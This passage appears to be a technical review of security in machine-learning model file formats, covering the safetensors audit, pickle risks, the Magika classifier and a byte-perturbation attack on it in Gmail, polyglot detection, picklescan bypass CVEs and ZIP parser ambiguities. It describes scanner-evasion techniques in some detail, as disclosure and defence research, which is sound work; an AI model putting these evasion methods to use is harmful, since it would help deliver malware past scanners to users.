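| 8 to 67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | 60 |
| 68 to 83 | Four zeros of 4 bytes each | 16 |

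Here N is 60 and E is 16, so the left side of the equation is 8 + 60 + 16 = 84, which is the length of the file. If someone adds one byte at the end, L becomes 85 but the left side is still 84, and the library returns the error "incomplete metadata, file not fully covered" instead of loading the file. Changing the tensor's end position from 16 to 17 would balance the equation, but the file would fail the check on the tensor's length, because four values of 4 bytes each take 16 bytes.

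These checks cover the position and number of the tensor bytes, but not their values. A tensor can therefore contain bytes that a program for another format would recognise. The format description also requires the header to begin with an opening brace. An earlier version of Safetensors enforced this, but the check is switched off in the current code. JSON allows white space before the brace, so a type detector that requires a brace at byte 8 may reject a file that the library loads.

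### The 2023 audit

The length rule was missing from the version that Trail of Bits audited in March 2023 for the AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. Two consultants spent a week on the library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity. The first was that the library checked that the tensors followed one another but not that the last one ended where the file did, so anyone could add data to the end and the file would still be valid.

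This made polyglots easy to create, because formats such as ZIP and PDF allow other data before their own. The auditors made safetensors files that were also valid as Keras models, PDFs, ZIP archives and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. They distributed the audit report as a polyglot that opened as a PDF and could be unzipped to extract the four examples. They warned that a file could hold a clean model in its safetensors part and a tampered one in its Keras part, so two programs could load different models from it. The ZIP part could also hold ordinary malware.

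The auditors found that polyglots could also be made using the start of the file. Safetensors has no magic bytes, so its first 8 bytes, which give the header length, can also contain another format's magic bytes. This could work even for formats that must start at the first byte of a file. The limit on header size rules out many of these polyglots. For example, the letters `GGUF`, read as a number, would require a header of more than 1.1 billion bytes.

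Hugging Face added the length rule in response to the first finding. When the auditors checked the fixes in April 2023, they counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For the remaining one, Hugging Face had banned empty tensors but then lifted the ban because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

Some of the resolved findings still leave a risk. The auditors noted that JSON, which safetensors uses for its header, does not specify what a program should do when a name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, Python's JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Two independent safetensors loaders could therefore read different tensors from one file. Hugging Face improved the documentation, but that does not change how other people's programs behave. The auditors had also recommended replacing JSON and adding magic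 bytes and a version number, but safetensors files still have a JSON header and begin with its length.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code. That is fair for the format itself, but the auditors did find such a risk in the script that converts PyTorch models to safetensors. The script loaded the original pickle without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its servers. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt.

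### Pickle and safetensors in 2025 and 2026

Safetensors spread quickly among large language models. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2025 that many leading models used it by default. In April 2026 the format joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). PyTorch now calls pickle "unsafe" on its *Safetensors* page.

Pickle files remained common all the same. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The monthly downloads broke down as follows:

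| Repositories containing | Downloads per month |
|---|---|
| Any pickle model | More than 2.1 billion |
| Both pickle and safetensors models | 1.7 billion |
| Only pickle models | More than 400 million |

The first figure overstates how often people load pickles, because many repositories keep an old pickle beside its safetensors replacement and users may download only the replacement. The pickle-only repositories are better evidence that people still depended on pickle, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. The researchers identified formats by file extension, so they may have misclassified some files.

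Avoiding pickle doesn't remove every risk, because a repository with safetensors weights may also contain Python files that the loader runs if the user permits it. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with such files across five model hubs.

For models that exist only as pickles, PyTorch offers weights-only loading, which lets a pickle rebuild only object types on a short permitted list. PyTorch introduced this mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to trace the imports in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed something the default list did not permit. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries, including flair, turn weights-only loading off so that their models will open, and their users have to rely on a scanner or their own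 judgment.

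## 2024 and 2025: classifiers learn file types from bytes

Picklescan relied on file extensions, which magic bytes could not have replaced because several model formats lack them. Another approach is to train a classifier on many files to learn which byte patterns go with which file type. Amirani and colleagues tried this in 2008 with six types. By 2024, Google was running such a classifier on hundreds of billions of files a week.

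### How Magika works

Google released its classifier, a small neural network called Magika, as open source in February 2024. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. It strips white space from both ends of a file, then uses only 512 bytes from the start, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, so a large file takes hardly longer than a small one. From these bytes, the network computes a probability for each of 113 file types, and the probabilities add up to 1.

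Magika returns the most probable type among those that reach a minimum probability. The minimum varies by type because the researchers found that a probability of 0.80 was good evidence for HTML but poor evidence for PDF. If no type reaches its minimum, Magika returns a generic label for text or for unknown binary data.

The researchers trained Magika on 24 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub and from VirusTotal. They labeled each file by its extension and checked the label with simple rules, for example that a Windows program must start with `MZ`. They also left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged as malicious, because such files are more likely to have a disguised type. This kept wrong labels out of the data, but Magika therefore learned mostly from files that nobody had tried to disguise. The test files came from the same collection.

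The researchers compared Magika with older tools on 1.2 million test files, using a measure called F1. For a given type, precision is the share of files with that label that really are of that type, and recall is the share of files of that type that receive the label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first three columns of scores cover only the types that each tool supports:

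| Tool | Binary types | Text types | Supported types overall | All 113 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 92% | 67% | 84% | 72% |
| `file`, reporting MIME types | 96% | 68% | 88% | 70% |
| exiftool | 93% | 70% | 87% | 39% |
| TrID | 93% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| guesslang | None supported | 77% | 77% | 19% |
| Magika | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Magika's advantage is largest for text, which has few fixed signatures. In one of the researchers' examples, `file` recognised a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign. For binary files, which include most model formats, the best older tool was only 4 points behind. But Magika did much better at telling apart formats that share a container. JAR files, which hold Java programs, and PyTorch models are both ZIP archives with particular contents. Magika scored 98% on JAR files, while the best older tool scored 74%.

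Google uses Magika to identify the file type of Gmail attachments and choose which malware scanners to run, because specialised scanners are too slow to run on every attachment. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day Magika sends scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files that older methods would not have sent to them.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported support for more than 200 file types. Google could not find thousands of real samples of the rarer types, so it used its language model Gemini to translate existing files into other formats and trained Magika on the results. The project page, *Magika*, still gives an average precision and recall of about 99%. The current model no longer reads the middle of a file. According to the documentation for an Elixir version of *Magika*, it reads 1,024 bytes from each end, and the source code of *magika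 1.1.0* has settings for only the start and end.

### Why the most likely type is the wrong answer

These scores show that Magika nearly always names the type of an ordinary file correctly. A security router has a different job. It has to find every type that some program on the recipient's computer might accept, and send the file to a scanner for each. Call this set of types T(x), where x is the file. Magika instead returns the single type t that maximises

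p(t | s(x)),

the probability of t given s(x), the bytes it sampled.

A file that is both a valid image and a valid ZIP archive has at least two types in T(x). Magika's probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one type means less for the others, and it reports only one type. The answer "image" would be correct, but it would send the file to an image scanner and leave the archive unexamined. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that users could look at the several most likely types, but they did not test how well that works.

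Skipping a needed scan is also much worse than running an unnecessary one, because it can let malware through instead of just wasting some computing time. Running the archive scanner may well be worthwhile if a file has a 5% chance of being an archive, but a router that acts only on the top label won't run it.

Sampling causes a separate problem, because two files with the same sampled bytes get the same label even if the rest of their contents differ. The current version of Magika reads 2,048 bytes, about 0.00004% of a 5-gigabyte model file. Although it reads the end of the file, it can still miss a ZIP archive's end record. A long comment can push the record out of the last 1,024 bytes, but a ZIP reader will still find it.

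### Polyglots in real attacks

Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a classifier for polyglots, which are files with more than one type. Their paper, *Where the Polyglots Are*, was later retitled *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*. They first checked whether attackers really use polyglots. Between November 2022 and January 2023 they searched public threat reports and malware databases, and found 15 attack chains and 30 polyglot samples. They excluded files that only carried encrypted instructions for another piece of malware. Since many reports describe polyglots without using the word, the true number of cases is probably higher.

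In 15 of the 30 samples, the hidden part was an HTA file, a kind of web page that Windows runs as a program. In another 10, it was a script in PHP, a language for websites. Sixteen samples looked like images, and none was a model file. HTA is easy to hide because the Windows program that opens it skips data it does not recognize and does not require a signature. The banking trojan IcedID, for example, used a file that was both a Windows help document and an HTA. The help document showed the victim a harmless window while the HTA part launched the malware.

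Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products examined 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and JAR files. The products detected none of them. The products probably identified each file as a JPEG and never analysed the JAR, but the researchers could not confirm this.

To train a detector, the researchers collected harmless files of 13 formats from GitHub and wrote a program that combined them into polyglots in the ways attackers had. They have not released the program, because attackers could use it too. They discarded files whose extension did not match the contents and files that a suitable parser could not open, but kept malformed HTA files, since Windows accepts those. The files used to make polyglots did not also appear on their own in the dataset, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a familiar file with something added.

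The detector, PolyConv, is a modified version of MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. PolyConv examines 16 bytes at a time instead of MalConv's 512 and moves forward 8 bytes at each step, which helps it detect a short script inside a large image. One version of PolyConv classifies whether a file is a polyglot, and another lists all the formats it finds.

The researchers compared PolyConv with five existing tools. The table gives F1 scores:

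| Tool | What it does | Deciding whether a file is a polyglot | Naming all its formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | Matches signatures | Below 93.32%; reported extra formats in some ordinary files | Below 83.74%; called JavaScript and PowerShell scripts plain text |
| binwalk | Searches for files inside other files | Below 93.32% | Below 83.74% |
| TrID | Matches signatures and lists many possible types | Below 93.32% | Left out, because its long lists of guesses put it at a disadvantage |
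| polydet | Looks for polyglots | Below 93.32% | 83.74% |
| PolyFile | Looks for unusual files | 93.32% | Below 83.74% |
| PolyConv | Applies a trained neural network | 99.20% | 99.47% |

The existing tools raised few false alarms but missed many polyglots. PolyConv clearly did better, with an F1 of 99.20%, but a high score was easy to get on this test set, which contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. If F1 treats polyglots as the type to be found, a program that called every file a polyglot would have 95.5% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 97.7%, which is higher than any of the five existing tools scored. By the same arithmetic, PolyConv could have mislabelled as many as a third of the ordinary files and still scored 99.20%. That error rate would make it unusable on a mail server, where nearly every file is ordinary.

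The paper also reports that the area under PolyConv's precision-recall curve, which measures performance across all possible cut-offs, was 0.99998 out of 1. PolyConv gave almost all the polyglots higher scores than the ordinary files, so a better cut-off could prevent most errors. MalConv, which lacks PolyConv's design changes, reached 0.99989 after retraining on the same files. Most of the improvement over existing tools therefore seems to come from training on polyglots, not from the new design.

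PolyConv's performance on other polyglots is less certain. The same program made the training and test polyglots, and Koch and colleagues cannot guarantee good results on formats outside the training data. The training data included ZIP but no model format. PolyConv also has a maximum input size, so a large enough file can hide a second format beyond the part it reads. This limit is especially important for model files, which are often gigabytes in size. The researchers warn that scanning only the start and end would not solve the problem, because an attacker could put the second file near the middle.

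For images, the researchers also tried removing the second format instead of detecting it. Their tool ImSan opens an image and saves only what a program needs to display it. It cleaned all 392 polyglots in their test.

### The attack on Magika in Gmail

Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that small deliberate changes to a file might fool Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) reported how small those changes could be. The Gmail team had given the researchers permission to test the live system.

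Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware, then uses Magika and other type detectors to choose a specialised scanner. The researchers assumed an attacker whose malware was new enough to pass the signature check and who wanted Gmail to send it to the wrong scanner. They considered two kinds of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has Magika's exact weights, which was realistic because Gmail used the weights that Google had published. In a transfer attack, the weights are secret, so the attacker trains substitute models on similar data and hopes that a file that fools them will also fool Gmail.

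For the white-box attack, the researchers used the published weights to find the bytes that most affected Magika's classification. They tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them, but this test did not require the altered files to open. The researchers then took seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only bytes that the intended program ignores, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes gave a 90% success rate, and with more changes every attack succeeded. Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of the sample Magika reads from each file, and an attacker can ignore everything outside that sample.

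The evidence about Gmail as a whole is much more limited. The researchers sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account they controlled, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they also had to make Gmail's other type detectors misidentify it. They left off the `.pdf` extension because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension to its PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified them. Ubuntu Linux still opened the file as a PDF, but on other systems the victim might have had to restore the extension. The experiment proves that the attack could work, but it did not measure a success rate for Gmail. It also shows that an extension, though unreliable, can be a useful reason to run an additional scan.

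The researchers then looked for a defence against transfer attacks. Several standard ideas helped at first but had serious weaknesses:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | With one substitute model, 10-byte changes succeeded 35% of the time instead of 90%, but more substitutes brought the rate back up |
| Sample different parts of the file | Attackers with many substitute models still succeeded more than 90% of the time |
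| Train the private model on altered files | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 |
| Train the public model to react to changes differently from the private one | Attackers could overcome this by training more substitutes |

Google adopted a defence based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of 16 bytes over several rounds. Gmail applies one round to the sampled bytes before passing them to the classifier. One round preserves enough patterns for a classifier trained on scrambled samples to recognise file types, but further rounds made it much less accurate. An attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a byte will affect the scrambled sample. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed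 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who obtained the key and weights, or who could test a very large number of files against Gmail, might still get through. Changing many bytes at random can also cause errors. Encryption does not help with polyglots, because the classifier still reads only a sample of each file and returns only one type.

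### Which model formats the tools recognise

Magika's original 113 types included the ZIP and tar containers that hold many models, but no model formats. The library's present list, *Enum ContentType*, has labels for pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, HDF5 and ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning libraries. It has no label for safetensors or GGUF, so Magika can only give files in those formats a generic label or another type's label.

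Older tools have different gaps. In early 2025 a user of `file` reported that version 5.46 identified GGUF models only as "data" (noahbpeterson (2025), in *Add support for gguf files*), and the developers added support that March. ClamAV gained signatures for GGUF, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite, a format for models on phones and other small devices, through a 2025 change by Snyder, in *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures*. Trail of Bits maintains a list of model formats and tools that can identify them, *ml file formats*. The table compares this list with Magika's labels and the ClamAV change:

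| Format | Magika | ClamAV's 2025 change | Tool on Trail of Bits' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | No | PolyFile |
| PyTorch | Yes | No | Fickling |
| NumPy | Yes | No | None |
| HDF5 | Yes | No | None |
| ONNX | Yes | Yes | None |
| Keras (`.keras`) | No | No | None |
| joblib | No | No | PolyFile |
| Safetensors | No | No | PolyFile |
| GGUF | No | Yes | None |

A tool can recognise a format without being able to inspect it. Snyder's change included no parsers for the new formats, so ClamAV identified a GGUF file as an AI model but scanned it like any other binary data. Magika's PyTorch label likewise does not show which functions the pickle inside the model will call.

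## 2025: files that model scanners could not read but loaders could

In January 2025, ReversingLabs found malicious models in two Hugging Face repositories that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. The models contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and carries out the commands it receives. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI, a name that covers two largely unrelated features of the files.

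PyTorch packs a model as a ZIP archive, but whoever made these models used 7z. ReversingLabs considers this the likely reason picklescan did not flag them. But `torch.load` could not open them, so a victim who loaded a model in the usual way would have seen an error, and the reverse shell would not have run. The attack could work only if the victim unpacked the archive and then loaded the pickle inside.

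The other feature was that the pickle itself was broken. The instructions for the reverse shell came at the start, and the pickle became invalid shortly after them, so Python could not have finished rebuilding an object from it. This feature is more serious because a broken pickle can still run its first instructions on any machine that loads it, whatever the archive format.

### The one-byte experiment

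ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle that creates a text file. picklescan warned about the pickle, and loading it created the file. The researchers then inserted one byte just before the STOP opcode, which made the end of the pickle unreadable. This time picklescan reported an error and did not mention the dangerous function. Loading the pickle also ended in an error, but only after Python had created the text file, because it ran the earlier instructions before reaching the inserted byte.

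picklescan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for dangerous imports. Suppose that a pickle has n opcodes and that opcode k is the first one Python cannot execute. Python executes opcodes 1 to k − 1 and then stops, so a scanner has to examine at least those. A scanner that insists on a valid pickle examines either all n opcodes or none, and an attacker can make sure it examines none by damaging the file anywhere after the malicious part.

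A scanner can reasonably give up on a broken file in a format like safetensors, whose library checks the header before returning any tensors. But a pickle can run code while it loads, and an error at the end does not undo what that code did.

Hugging Face changed picklescan to report threats in broken pickles too. This works as long as the scanner's parser gets at least as far as the loader. If the parser fails at opcode j and the loader continues until a later opcode k, opcodes j to k − 1 run unscanned. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) reports four differences of this kind between Python's loaders and the disassembler that picklescan uses.

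ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. The reverse shell was real and had a fixed address to connect to, but ReversingLabs thought the models looked "more like a proof-of-concept" for a new method. They did not imitate a popular model, and one repository was named "who-r-u" followed by a long row of zeros. Since `torch.load` could not open them either, they were probably somebody's test of Hugging Face's defences. ReversingLabs mentions no victims. It sells a scanner that flagged the models for executing code, starting processes and using the network, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

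### How `torch.load` chooses a format

Later in 2025, researchers disclosed several flaws that let a model get past picklescan and still load in PyTorch. The way PyTorch opens a file helps explain why these bypasses worked.

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, in a version from before 2.6, shows that `torch.load` ignores the file's name and checks whether the first four bytes are 50 4B 03 04, the opening of a ZIP local header. If they are, PyTorch opens the file with its own ZIP reader. If not, it tries the formats it used before version 1.6, when it switched to ZIP.

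According to a comment in the code, this test is deliberately stricter than the one in Python's `zipfile` module, which accepts a file with a ZIP signature anywhere in it. If a file has other data in front of the archive, Python can therefore recognize it as a ZIP file when PyTorch does not.

`torch.load` first looks in the archive for a member named `constants.pkl`. If it finds one, it treats the archive as TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's code along with its weights, and passes it to another function. Otherwise it runs the pickle in the member named `data.pkl`, which refers to weights stored in other members.

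picklescan read archives with Python's `zipfile`. PyTorch is stricter than `zipfile` about what counts as a ZIP archive, but more lenient when it reads one, and three of the five flaws below come from that leniency.

### Unexpected extensions inside an archive

Trevor Madge, of the software security company Sonatype, found the first three flaws. GitLab's *PyTorch Model Files Can Bypass Pickle Scanners via Unexpected Pickle Extensions* (2025) describes CVE-2025-1889, published in March. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) picklescan used extensions to decide which files in an archive to scan, so it skipped a malicious pickle with an unusual extension.

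GitLab adds that `torch.load` still loads the hidden pickle, although PyTorch normally runs only `data.pkl` and would skip the hidden pickle too. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1889*, the attack relied on a call inside `data.pkl`. A pickle can call functions, including `torch.load`, which can be set to run a different file in the archive.

picklescan did scan `data.pkl`, so it had a chance to notice that call. Sonatype recommended adding `torch.load` and a helper function to the denylist, which suggests that both were missing. The attack therefore needed two gaps, one in the choice of members and one in the list of dangerous functions. Either would have been less useful to an attacker alone.

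Sonatype also recommended scanning every member, whatever its name, and recognising pickles by the bytes 80 05. Scanning every member is the better idea, because the bytes 80 05 mark only protocol 5, and a scanner that relied on them would miss pickles in every older protocol.

### Mismatched names and false flags

When Python's `zipfile` opens a member, it compares the name in the local header with the one in the central directory and raises an error if they differ. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944* reports that this error made picklescan crash before scanning the member. PyTorch's reader ignored the difference and loaded the model.

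Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* describes a similar problem with the flags in a ZIP header. Sonatype tested three flag bits, one that marks a member as encrypted and two that declare features Python's `zipfile` module does not support. `zipfile` refuses to read a member with any of these bits set, even if its data is ordinary, but PyTorch still loaded the archive.

Sonatype describes a malicious pickle with altered flags that PyTorch still loads, but the demonstration shows slightly less. In the test, the altered flag was on an extra member with meaningless contents, and PyTorch loaded a harmless model from the same archive. The test shows that one unreadable member was enough to stop picklescan from finishing its scan of the archive, including the pickle that PyTorch would run. It does not show that PyTorch can read a member with an altered flag, because `torch.load` had no reason to open that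 member. The test also turned off weights-only loading.

For both flaws, Sonatype recommended a more tolerant ZIP parser that continues after a minor inconsistency. picklescan needed one, but when a member has two names, a scanner should also use the same name as the loader. In Sonatype's example, the central directory had the correct name and PyTorch found the pickle, so PyTorch evidently used the name in the central directory. A tolerant scanner that used the local header could read the archive without error and still misidentify which member was `data.pkl`.

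### A raw pickle named `.bin`

David Cohen of JFrog found the simplest of the five flaws. In JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025), picklescan detects a known malicious pickle with the extension `.pkl` but misses it when only the extension is changed to `.bin`.

Because of the new extension, picklescan's `scan_bytes` function sent the file to the PyTorch parser. That parser could not find the right magic number in an ordinary pickle, so it stopped with an error. `scan_bytes` caught the error and returned an empty list of findings with a flag marking the scan as failed. picklescan's function for plain pickles would have found the malicious import, but `scan_bytes` never called that function.

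No later step could correct a wrong choice of parser. Renaming a file would not have got it past the antivirus scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested in 2012, but it worked on picklescan in 2025. The `.bin` extension also doesn't look suspicious on a model-sharing site, because thousands of genuine PyTorch models use it.

JFrog says that PyTorch loads the renamed file successfully because it identifies files by their contents. The part about contents is right, but PyTorch's source code shows that the loading itself would normally fail. A plain pickle does not begin with the ZIP bytes, so `torch.load` sends it down the old path, which works as follows:

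1. PyTorch tries to read the file as a tar archive, its oldest format.
2. If that fails, it goes back to the start of the file and runs the pickle it finds there. In a genuine file, this pickle produces a fixed 24-digit number, the format's magic number.
3. It compares the result with the number it expects, and stops with an error if they differ.
4. It runs four more pickles, which contain the format version, some information about the computer that saved the file, the model, and a list of its blocks of weights. The weights themselves follow.

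With most formats, checking the magic number is safe because a program can compare the bytes without interpreting them. In this format, the magic number is the result of a small pickle program, so `torch.load` can check it only by running whatever program the file contains.

A malicious pickle therefore runs its code in step 2. Step 3 then fails, and the user sees "Invalid magic number; corrupt file?", which looks like the result of a bad download. The attack succeeds even though the model does not load, just as in ReversingLabs' one-byte experiment. The 7z models from January would have failed one step earlier, before Python executed anything, because the first byte of a 7z archive is not a pickle opcode.

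The old format has five pickles in a row, so a scanner that stops at the first STOP opcode would also miss the one that contains the model.

picklescan's own way of reading the magic number caused another flaw, which GitLab's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026) describes. picklescan disassembled the first pickle and looked for a whole number written in it. But since PyTorch runs the pickle, the number does not have to be written there, because the pickle can compute it. PyTorch then gets the right number and goes on to load the model, while picklescan finds no number and gives up. In the example in OSV's copy of the advisory, picklescan's summary gives zero files scanned and zero infected. OSV lists every version before 1.0.3 as affected, including those that already had the fix for the `.bin` flaw.

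For that fix, Strobes' *CVE-2025-10155* suggests trying the PyTorch parser if the extension calls for it, then scanning the file as a plain pickle whether or not that parser succeeded. The actual patch, described in Miggo's *GHSA-jgw4-cr84-mqxg*, removed the early return, so picklescan no longer stops when the PyTorch parser fails. Both versions catch JFrog's renamed file, but Strobes' is safer in principle because two parsers may accept the same file and interpret it differently.

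Weights-only loading limited who was at risk. In this mode, PyTorch reads everything on the old path with its restricted pickle reader, including the magic number, so a call to a forbidden function fails in step 2. But in Debian's copy of the PyTorch 2.6 source code, the mode is not the default if the calling program supplies its own pickle module. It also doesn't protect people who turn it off or who open the file with Python's pickle library instead of PyTorch.

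### A wrong checksum

Cohen also reported CVE-2025-10156, in which the scanner and the loader treat a bad checksum differently. Python's `zipfile` raises an error if a member's CRC-32 does not match the stored value. According to JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via ZIP file bad CRC* (2025), this error made picklescan halt, so it did not scan the archive's other members either. PyTorch can load the same archive because a build option turns off its checksum test.

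PyTorch ignored a checksum that picklescan verified. Jana and Shmatikov's most successful attack used the opposite mismatch, in which antivirus scanners ignored a checksum that the tar program verified. A scanner's developers cannot solve this by always being strict or always being lenient, because the right choice depends on the loader.

NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-10156 Detail*, links to a file called `relaxed_zipfile` in picklescan 0.0.29. By then picklescan evidently had its own, more tolerant ZIP reader, as Sonatype had recommended in the spring. That reader ignored some inconsistencies but not the one behind this flaw. Fixing differences between how the scanner and loaders read files only as researchers report them leaves the unreported ones in place.

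For its advisory, JFrog used an ordinary public text-search model from Jina AI that already had a bad checksum, rather than constructing a file. JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason, which is the fail-closed rule. This rule would have stopped four of the five attacks described here, provided that the calling program noticed the error. It would not have stopped CVE-2025-1889, in which picklescan skipped the hidden pickle without any error. It would also have removed Jina AI's model, although nobody has alleged that the model is malicious.

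JFrog's advisory suggests a less drastic approach, in which the scanner warns about the checksum and scans whatever it can still read. This keeps failed scans rare, so blocking the files that cause them is less disruptive. Blocking is still necessary because there will always be some files that the loader can read but the scanner cannot.

A program that calls picklescan can also miss the failure. After the `.bin` error, picklescan returned an empty list of findings and a separate flag showing that it had not scanned the file. A program that checked only the list would treat the file as clean. Whether a failed scan counts as a bypass therefore depends partly on how people connect the scanner to the rest of their system. Hugging Face's site evidently failed open in January 2025, since visitors could download ReversingLabs' two models without seeing an "unsafe" label.

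### Severity scores and real attacks

All five flaws have severity scores on a standard scale from 0 to 10:

| Flaw | What is unusual about the file | First fixed version of picklescan | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | A pickle in the archive has an unexpected extension | 0.0.22 | 9.8, in GitLab's database |
| CVE-2025-1944 | A member has two different names | 0.0.23 | 5.3, according to Sonatype |
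| CVE-2025-1945 | A member's flags are false | 0.0.23 | 5.3, according to Sonatype |
| CVE-2025-10155 | A plain pickle has a PyTorch extension | 0.0.31 | 9.3, according to JFrog |
| CVE-2025-10156 | A member has the wrong checksum | 0.0.31 | 9.3, according to JFrog |

These scores are a poor guide to which flaw is worse. Both the mismatched name and the wrong checksum make `zipfile` raise an error, which stops picklescan, while PyTorch still loads the model. Sonatype scored the mismatched name 5.3, assuming that a user has to take part in the attack and that the direct damage is slight. JFrog scored the wrong checksum 9.3, assuming that no user has to do anything and that the damage is severe. JFrog is right about the possible damage, but someone still has to load the model. NIST can publish its own score but lists only JFrog's.

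The scores also don't reflect whether anyone has used the flaws. Madge and Cohen found them by testing picklescan, and in their advisories they describe what an attacker could do but don't report any attacks. JFrog told picklescan's maintainers on June 29, 2025, and they released the fix on September 2, before JFrog published any details. Applegate and Kellas mention malicious models on Hugging Face that made scanners fail with an error, but they give no numbers, and nullifAI already fits that description.

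The flaws are therefore solid evidence that these attacks were possible, but much weaker evidence that criminals were carrying them out. The lack of reported cases does not rule out attacks, because a scanner that misses a file raises no alarm, and a victim who sees "corrupt file?" may just delete the download. Someone looking for past attacks could start by rescanning the models whose scans had failed, using a fixed version of the scanner.

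### Differences between ZIP parsers in general

picklescan's trouble with ZIP archives was not unusual. You, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. Their program, ZipDiff, makes altered ZIP files, gives each one to all the parsers and looks for differences in what they extract. From the results, the researchers identified 14 types of ambiguity, of which 10 were new.

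They then built sample files for each type and tested every pair of parsers. Fifty parsers make

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs, and You and colleagues found at least one type of ambiguity that affected 1,221 of them, or 99.7%. A pair counts if a single type of ambiguity makes the two parsers differ, so the figure does not tell us how many of the differences would be useful to an attacker. It does mean that somebody who writes a scanner with one ZIP parser, for a loader that uses another, should expect them to disagree about some file.

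The researchers demonstrated that some of the differences could be exploited. They got past the scanners of secure email gateways, made an office document show different content in different programs, and impersonated extensions for the code editor VS Code. They also altered signed Java archives in a way that the signature check in Spring Boot, a Java framework, did not detect. Gmail and two other email providers paid them rewards, and the developers of Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a CVE.

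You and colleagues blame the specification, which is too imprecise to settle how a parser should treat unusual files. The format's age makes this worse, because developers keep supporting old archive features, and old bugs, so that existing files will still open. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security, points this out in its review of a series of ZIP and tar vulnerabilities in Python and its package system since 2024. ZIP files have also received less scrutiny than program files, according to CrowdStrike's *Preventing Exploitation of the ZIP File Format*, because a ZIP archive usually can't run by itself. That reason is weaker for a PyTorch model, which is a ZIP archive with a program inside.

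### Zombie ZIP

A technique called Zombie ZIP exposed a different and less serious problem than it first appeared to. In March 2026 it seemed to show that almost no antivirus program could read ZIP archives properly.

In a Zombie ZIP, the header of a compressed member marks it as uncompressed. Stevens (2026) explains in *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)* that most antivirus engines miss what is inside. They rely on the header and scan the compressed bytes as if they were the original file, so signatures for the original malware do not match.

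*Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that about a week after the disclosure, around 60 of 63 antivirus products failed to detect malware hidden this way. Malwarebytes says its own products passed but does not say who ran the test or which other products were included, so the figure is best treated as rough. It quotes the original disclosure, a GitHub repository by Christopher Aziz, to explain the method, but does not cite it as the source of the figure. Cisco confirmed that ClamAV, which it maintains, could not scan these files.

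A Zombie ZIP would not count as an exploit in Jana and Shmatikov's 2012 study, although the high rate of missed files resembles their results. They counted an exploit only if at least one real application could still open the altered file. The Zombie ZIP's checksum is for the uncompressed data, so a program that follows the header finds a mismatch. 7-Zip, unzip and Python's `zipfile` all report an error and do not recover the malware. Only a special program that ignores the header can recover it, and an attacker who can already run such a program on the victim's computer has little need for the header trick.

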